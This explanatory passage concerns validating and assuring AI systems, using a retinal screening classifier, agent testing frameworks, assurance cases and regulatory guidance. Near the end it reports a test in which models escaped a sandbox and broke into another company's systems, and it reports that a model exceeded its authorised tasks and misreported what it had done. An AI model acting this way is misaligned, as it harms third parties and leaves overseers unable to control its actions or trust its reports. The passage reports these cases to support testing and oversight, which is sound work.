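The clinic should decide in advance what it will do when something changes or goes wrong. Before using a new camera on patients, or making any other planned change, it should run new tests. If an alarm is unexplained, the clinic should investigate, perhaps with human graders checking every photograph in the meantime. It should stop using the classifier if, for example, the evidence suggests that sensitivity has fallen below 80%. Somebody must have the authority to stop it at once, and the hospital's graders must still be available to take over.

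The clinic also has to test its monitoring, as Srivastava proposes. It could run a batch of old, badly blurred photographs through a copy of the system and check whether the alarm sounds and whether anyone responds.

### Changes agreed in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a medical device. This protects patients from untested updates but can delay useful ones. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. If the FDA authorises a plan with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without a new application.

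A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The retinal vendor might plan to retrain its classifier on photographs from a second camera. It would have to specify in advance which data it will use, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will inform clinics. If the new version fails those tests, the vendor can't release it under the plan. The FDA expects the changes to keep the device within its intended use, so the vendor couldn't use this plan to start screening for a different disease.

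The value of such a plan depends on its tests. If the vendor may release any version whose sensitivity is no more than one percentage point below the previous version's, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over ten updates without breaking the rule. The vendor should also compare each version with the original. It needs fresh test photographs from time to time, so that it doesn't end up tuning the system to the old ones. A plan that works for the vendor doesn't show that a new version suits a particular clinic, so the manager should ask for notice of every update and repeat her own tests.

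### Testing what an agent does along the way

An agent can produce the right final result and still do something unacceptable along the way. Suppose an agent gives a customer the $40 refund she asked for, but opens the records of 500 other customers to find her order. A test that checks only the refund would count this as a success. The agent might also have skipped a required identity check, which didn't affect the result because the customer was genuine.

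Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose validating agents used in drug development by examining the whole trajectory: the agent's plans, the information it retrieves, its use of tools, its hand-offs to other agents and the points where people intervene. In one example, a system ranks hospitals as sites for a clinical trial. One component correctly reads the trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves past recruitment figures, but the hand-off between them omits each hospital's current capacity, so the final ranking looks plausible but is misleading.

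A person who reviews only the ranking would probably miss this. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore treat human review as a part of the system that needs its own tests. They consider it effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A manager who sees the refund agent's completed refunds at the end of the day can notice a suspicious payment but can't stop it.

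VITAL has four stages. An organisation describes the intended use and its risks, sets up controls such as limited permissions, tests the agent's behaviour, and documents the evidence. The amount of testing depends on a risk score:

*R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact*

*A* runs from 1, for an agent that only looks up information, to 10, for one that changes its own behaviour over time. The other three are multipliers, which rise as mistakes become harder to undo, as the agent's work becomes harder to follow, and as patients have more at stake. An agent that helps to design clinical trials gets 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 30, which counts as "very high". Human review doesn't lower this initial score, so an organisation can't avoid testing a risky agent by promising that someone will check its work.

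Testing requires a log of each run, including the task, the instructions, the sources retrieved, every tool call and its result, the software versions, and any human reviewer's actions. A change to the model, prompts, tools, permissions or data sources can then trigger new tests.

An agent may have several acceptable ways to do a job, so testers shouldn't insist on one exact sequence of steps. It is more useful to check that the agent always completes the required actions and never takes a forbidden one. For example, the refund agent could look up the order before or after checking the delivery date, but it must check the customer's identity before it pays.

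The test environment needs checking too. Burugupalli and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities, exploited a flaw in a proxy server, reached the open internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. They conclude that testers should treat the barriers around an agent as controls that can fail, and include them in the validation.

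There is no evidence yet that VITAL finds more faults than existing methods. Its developers, many of whom work for AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA, based it on 113 published sources and 18 interviews. They worked through four applications, two of them based on real systems at AstraZeneca. They chose the multipliers for illustration. When they tried a set with smaller differences, three of the four applications dropped to a lower risk category, which could mean less testing for the same agent. They plan a study of 12 to 18 months on three to five systems at two or more organisations. It will measure whether independent assessors assign the same risk category and how many known failures from a list the tests detect.

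## From evidence to a decision about use

By now, the clinic's manager could have the vendor's test results, results from her own test on local patients, stress tests with hazy and off-centre photographs, notes on how nurses dealt with rejected images, and a monitoring plan. Some of the findings are good and some aren't, and she still has to decide whether the classifier may send patients home without a doctor looking at their photographs.

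Engineers who build aircraft controls and nuclear safety systems often join such findings in an assurance case, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as an organised presentation of claims, argument and evidence. They start with a claim about the system in use and keep breaking it into smaller claims until each rests on something measured or observed. The argument explains why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

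An assurance case also lists its assumptions, such as that next year's patients will resemble this year's. Good cases record defeaters, which are reasons a claim may be false or the evidence may not support it. For example, if the ophthalmologists could see the classifier's output while they graded the photographs, their agreement with it would be weak evidence that it was right. Bloomfield and Rushby want a strong case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no realistic new information would overturn its conclusion, and they want people to test this by arguing against the case.

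### An assurance case for the retinal clinic

Suppose the manager wants to show that, for the next year, the clinic can let the classifier decide which of its diabetic patients see a specialist, with no doctor checking the rest. The classifier refers about 180 of every 1,000 patients, so she has arranged 200 specialist appointments per 1,000 instead of 120. Before testing, she and an eye specialist set a pass mark that requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 80% in each main group of patients.

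They then test the classifier on 1,500 patients, 500 of whom have cataracts. A tenth of each group has referable retinopathy.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater to rule out | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference grades are right | Three ophthalmologists graded each patient separately | The graders saw the classifier's output | Supported |
| The classifier finds disease in patients without cataracts | It referred 96 of 100 sick patients (interval 90% to 98%) | The vendor had trained it on some of these patients | Supported |
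| It finds disease in patients with cataracts | It referred 36 of 50 sick patients (interval 58% to 83%) | It misses signs behind the haze that graders can see | Not established |
| Patients with rejected photographs get an answer | In a trial, hospital graders read all the rejected photographs | Nurses keep retaking photographs and never send them on | Supported |
| Referred patients see a specialist in time | Appointment records from the trial | Patients can't travel to the appointment | Supported |
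| The clinic would notice if the classifier got worse | Staff responded to a planted fault, and people grade a random tenth of "do not refer" cases | Missed cases rise while referrals look normal | Supported |

The main claim covers every patient, so the argument needs all six rows. The interval for patients with cataracts extends slightly above 80%, so the result doesn't prove that the classifier falls short of 80% for them, but it also gives the manager no good reason to think the classifier reaches it. Srivastava would call this claim unresolved, and under his rules nobody may treat an unresolved claim as safe.

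### Why the other results don't compensate

If the manager combined the two groups, the classifier would pass, having found 132 of 150 sick patients (88%, with an interval of 82% to 92%). But for every 1,000 patients screened, it would miss about 12 sick people. About 9 of them would have cataracts, although only a third of the clinic's patients do.

Giving each claim a score and averaging the scores causes the same problem. Suppose the manager is 95% sure of five of the claims and 50% sure of the sixth. Her average confidence is 87.5%, which sounds reassuring. But the main claim is true only if all six are true, so:

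*P(all six are true) ≤ the lowest of the six probabilities*

Her confidence in the main claim therefore can't be above 50%. It could be as low as 25%, which is 100% minus all six doubts (five of 5% and one of 50%). Better evidence for the five strong claims could raise the lower limit to 50%, but not the upper limit.

The manager should instead drop the part of the main claim that lacks support. She can let the classifier decide for patients without cataracts and send photographs from patients with cataracts to the hospital's graders, as the clinic did before. Patients with cataracts will wait six weeks for an answer. If the graders find 95% of cases, the clinic will miss about 4 sick people per 1,000 instead of 12.

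This restriction needs evidence too, because a nurse has to recognise which patients have cataracts. Suppose she identifies 470 of the 500 patients with cataracts in the test. For every 1,000 people screened, about 20 with cataracts would still go to the classifier, and about two of those would be sick. The classifier would miss roughly one such sick patient for every 2,000 people screened. The manager can probably accept that, but she couldn't if the nurse recognised only half of the cataracts.

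Srivastava adds that a restriction has to block the route to harm. If the clinic used the classifier on only a tenth of its patients, it would miss fewer cases in total, but a sick patient with cataracts in that group would still have a 28% chance of being sent home.

### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose the Validity Case, a version of the assurance case for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. It requires the organisation to support the claim it relies on, limit its reliance to what the evidence supports, and give people an effective way to challenge and correct the result.

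The first duty covers every claim the organisation conveys, including those in its letters and on its screens. If the retinal clinic sends patients a letter saying "your eyes are healthy", it needs evidence about other eye diseases as well as retinopathy. It could avoid needing evidence about other diseases by writing "we found no sign of diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist".

Mukundan and colleagues derive these duties from *Puttaswamy*, a 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right. They extend its reasoning from the information an organisation collects to the conclusions it draws. For example, a job applicant may accept that an employer's record of her work history is accurate but object when the employer concludes that she lacks integrity. A right to correct the record wouldn't help her. They argue that the employer should have to justify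 its conclusion rather than leave her to disprove it. This extension is their own, so a court could accept the right to privacy and still reject the duty.

An assessor can reach four findings, each with its own response:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate it or withdraw it |
| The claim makes sense, but the evidence is too weak | Gather more, narrow the use or hold off |
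| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the use and reconsider past decisions |

The last response can take a lot of work. If the clinic learned in June that the classifier had been missing disease since January, it would have to call back the patients it had sent home in those months.

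In this scheme, the vendor supplies evidence of what the classifier can do and where it fails, and the clinic has to show that this evidence applies to its own patients and procedures. Neither the clinic's manager nor the assessor may let good results elsewhere offset a serious weakness.

Nobody has yet tested whether Validity Cases lead to better decisions. Mukundan and colleagues suggest checking whether different assessors reach consistent conclusions, whether people who complain get a remedy, and whether decisions are better than those made with existing methods. They wouldn't count additional documentation as success.

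### A trial of third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that found about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI offered no evidence, even suggestive, that they were usable or effective. Kim and colleagues built a prototype for outside assessors and tried it on two real systems.

The assessor first identifies the people responsible for each stage of a system's life, from deciding to build it to monitoring it. She interviews them, collects data and documents, and grades each aspect of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". She grades the process separately from its results, because a team might consult users carefully and still build something those users can't use. Her final report includes recommendations.

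The first system tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already retired it. Four employees who had worked on it described how it came about. Leaders had wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. The team hadn't properly consulted the people who would use the tool, and one of its designers described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

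The second system, which was still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three users. One user wanted to know how the system affected people who needed housing, but that user had no way to find out.

Six experts in assurance, auditing or governance then heard a ten-minute presentation of the method. They mostly found it comprehensive and easy to learn. Some worried that assessors would judge the same system differently, and one considered the method less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for an outside assessment, because its own team would know the business better.

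These findings help explain how projects go wrong, but they provide little evidence that the method can judge whether a system is fit for use. Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so they tested the interviews but not the assessment of outcomes. They also didn't speak to anyone who needed housing. They had used the first system to design the grading scale, so that system wasn't an independent test. They recruited the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and the accounting firm PwC helped sponsor the centre that funded the work. Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory and call for longer studies that compare teams with and without the method.

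### The Nimrod and the problem of paperwork

Critics of assurance cases often cite the loss of a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct, a danger created by the aircraft's design. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence drew up a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, and it should have identified this danger.

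Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE handed over its results with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because a team that has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would instead ask the team to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

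The Nimrod review is good evidence that a large organisation can complete a safety case without looking hard for danger. But it covers only one case, which people study because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often safety cases fail or whether the aircraft would have been safer without one. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be made shorter and easier to understand, not abandoned, and proposed calling them "risk cases".

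Recording defeaters is one reply to Leveson, because it makes the search for problems part of the job. This works only if someone wants to find problems. The retinal clinic could pay an ophthalmologist to look for patients the classifier would miss, and judge her work by the quality of the problems she finds.

Another reply is independent review. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for supporting the sign-off without checking the work properly. So an outside reviewer also needs enough time and access to check the evidence, and the freedom to refuse approval.

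A failing result is harder to explain away when people set the pass mark before testing. In the clinic's test, 36 of 50 (72%) is a fail whoever reads the result. If the manager had chosen the mark afterwards, she might have decided that 70% was good enough for patients with cataracts. She could still set a low mark in advance, so the reviewer should agree to the mark before the test begins.

### The FDA's seven steps

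In January 2025, the FDA proposed a method for judging AI models that companies use to support applications for drugs and biological products, such as vaccines. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* sets out seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question.
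3. Assess the risk from the model.
4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that context.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. If the model proves inadequate in step 7, the company can add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, test it more rigorously, add controls, change the model, or give up that use.

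Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, apply the steps to a model that predicts how each patient in a drug trial would do without the drug. Statisticians can use these predictions to remove some of the natural variation between patients, so the trial needs fewer people. If a trial would otherwise need *n* patients and the predictions have a correlation *r* with the outcomes, it needs about:

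*n(1 − r²)*

With *r* at 0.4, a trial of 1,000 patients could shrink to 840. If the true correlation is only 0.2, the trial needs 960 patients, and with only 840 its chance of detecting the drug's benefit would fall from the planned 90% to about 86%.

Smith and colleagues rate the consequence of such an error as low, because it doesn't endanger patients or bias the result. They acknowledge that it could keep an effective drug from being approved, so patients who needed that drug might disagree with the rating. They rate the model's influence as high if the trial shrinks a lot and low if it shrinks a little. They also suggest checking the predictions partway through the trial, without revealing who received the drug, and recruiting more patients if necessary. Several of them work for Unlearn.AI, which develops such models.

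The seven steps aren't final. The FDA marks the document "not for implementation", and the US Department of Health and Human Services still listed it as a draft in late July 2026. That month, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the FDA's leaders had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain.

The steps wouldn't apply to the retinal classifier. The FDA issued a separate draft in January 2025 for devices that use AI, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. A company can already make agreed updates to such a device under a change control plan.

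### NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is final but voluntary. Under MEASURE 2.5, organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the accompanying playbook separates construct, internal and external validity (internal validity concerns whether a study supports the relationship it reports). The playbook also discusses proxies for qualities such as honesty. An organisation that followed the playbook would have a good chance of catching the mistakes in the hospital and hiring examples.

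NIST is also working on more detailed documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results, while AI 800-3, described earlier, deals with the statistics. NIST acknowledges that such tests can't meet every goal of an evaluation. A benchmark with no human participants wouldn't have revealed that people got little benefit from medical chatbots.

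NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) is broader. It describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. An organisation starts from its goals, then selects tests and tools that produce data on the concepts it cares about. NIST published the draft in August and accepted comments until 6 October. The method could help a clinic choose tests that fit its use, but the clinic still has to set the right goals.

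NIST plans to propose an international standard for testing and validating AI. Its outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), uses the ISO 9000 definitions of verification and validation. NIST doesn't intend to prescribe methods, because they change too quickly. It also warns that organisations can't turn every requirement into a test, and that formal verification of large models is generally impossible. In July 2026, NIST still had only an outline. Once NIST finishes a full draft, standards bodies will have to agree to take it up, and they will probably change it.

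### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these practices compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring. Article 9 requires providers (the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name) to manage risks and to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance. Article 10 requires providers, among other things, to state their assumptions about what their data measure and represent, which should make it harder to use health spending as a measure of illness without saying so.

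Article 13 requires providers to give users clear information about a system's limits. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security. The Act doesn't give a number for "appropriate", so a provider whose classifier finds 72% of sick patients with cataracts has to justify that figure.

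Providers don't have to meet these requirements yet. An amendment, reported in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The later date would normally apply to the retinal classifier, although EU law on medical devices already requires clinical evidence.

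| Framework | Status | Failures it addresses | What it leaves to developers and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's seven steps | Draft, for drugs and biological products | Vague uses, unsuitable data, weak tests, models that get worse over time | How good the model must be |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Final, voluntary | Wrong targets, unsupported interpretations, use outside tested conditions | Whether to follow it, and all pass marks |
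| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, voluntary | Badly chosen, run or reported benchmarks | Evidence about users, workflow and outcomes |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, voluntary | Tests that don't match an organisation's goals | The goals, and what counts as success |
| NIST's planned testing standard | Outline | Confused terms and objectives | Specific test methods |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 10 and 13 to 15 | Law, with duties postponed | Poor data, unmanaged risks, missing information, weak oversight, fragile systems | Acceptable error rates, and whether the system improves outcomes |

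The number of missed cases the retinal clinic should accept depends on what happens to patients under its current process, so none of these frameworks can set that number.

### Choosing what to permit

The manager can approve the classifier for the whole use, restrict it, add safeguards, gather more evidence or withhold it. She should approve it for the whole use only if every claim she needs has enough support. A restriction makes sense when she can separate the patients for whom the evidence is good from the rest, as she can with cataracts.

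Safeguards help when something else can catch the system's errors. Srivastava describes how they work by splitting the average loss into three factors:

*P(failure) × P(harm, given a failure) × average severity of the harm*

Suppose an agent gets 1 refund in 100 wrong, a separate check stops 9 in 10 of those mistakes, and each mistake that gets through costs $40. The average loss is 0.01 × 0.1 × $40, or 4 cents per refund. The check reduces the share of mistakes that get through, and a limit on the size of refunds would reduce the cost of each one.

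A second check may add little if it misses the same mistakes as the first, as the two retinal classifiers in an earlier section did. If one check misses 10% of mistakes and another misses 20%, anywhere from 0% to 10% could get past both. Without evidence that the checks fail independently, the company should plan for 10%.

The average loss can also be low even when a rare failure would be disastrous. Srivastava would require organisations to work out what would happen in a severe but plausible case, such as a fault that affects both the agent and its checks on the busiest day of the year. If the company couldn't survive that, an average loss of 4 cents is no reason to approve the agent.

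Gathering more evidence is a good choice when people won't be exposed to harm in the meantime. The clinic could run the classifier on patients with cataracts while the hospital's graders continue to make the decisions, but it would need many more patients than before. With 50 sick patients, the classifier had to find 46 to pass, and a classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% would do so only 43% of the time. With 200 sick patients, the pass mark would be 172, and the same classifier would have about a 97% chance of passing. To find 200 sick patients, the clinic would have to screen about 2,000 people with cataracts.

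How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a rough scale on which weak assurance means a failure rate of about one in a thousand, modest assurance one in a million, and strong assurance one in a billion. They suggest one in a trillion for threats to human existence, and call all these figures speculative. Testing alone can't establish the higher levels, for the reasons given earlier.

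Sometimes an organisation can expand a system's use in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fleet that needs a failure rate of one per billion hours over its lifetime but will run for only 100,000 hours in its first year. If engineers already have good reasons to believe that the design has no faults, 10,000 hours of testing without a failure may justify the first year, and that year's experience can help justify the next. Without those reasons, the early users are taking part in the test. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, criticises staged release when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience.

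### Who should judge

Vendors know their systems best but have the most to gain from a favourable result. Srivastava grades the independence of evidence on four levels: the team that built or runs the system, a separate team under the same managers, an independent department with its own reporting line, and an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. When an error could do serious harm, he would not accept evidence from the first level alone. The person who approves the system should not be someone who evaluated it or whose budget benefits from it.

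The retinal clinic's manager therefore shouldn't be the only judge, since she would save money by replacing human graders. An ophthalmologist from another hospital could review the assurance case, and the clinic's medical director could make the decision. Patients and nurses should have a say in the pass marks, because they know the consequences of a missed case or a wasted journey. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, companies will be able to do the required assessment themselves for most of the listed uses, including hiring.

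### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers sometimes withhold a system that is better than its predecessor in important ways. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a model that could carry out long tasks with little human help, but shelved the release in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and communicating with users about its work.

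NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but that this improvement wasn't enough to justify release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. OpenAI didn't let the gain in persistence make up for the failures. Inaccurate reporting is particularly serious in such a model because users who check an agent's work often start from the agent's own account of it.

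The three news reports don't include the failure rates, the number of tests or the pass mark, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI set the right standard. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, which it had a commercial reason to release. Its decision to withhold the model is therefore more credible than a decision to release it would have been on the same undisclosed evidence.
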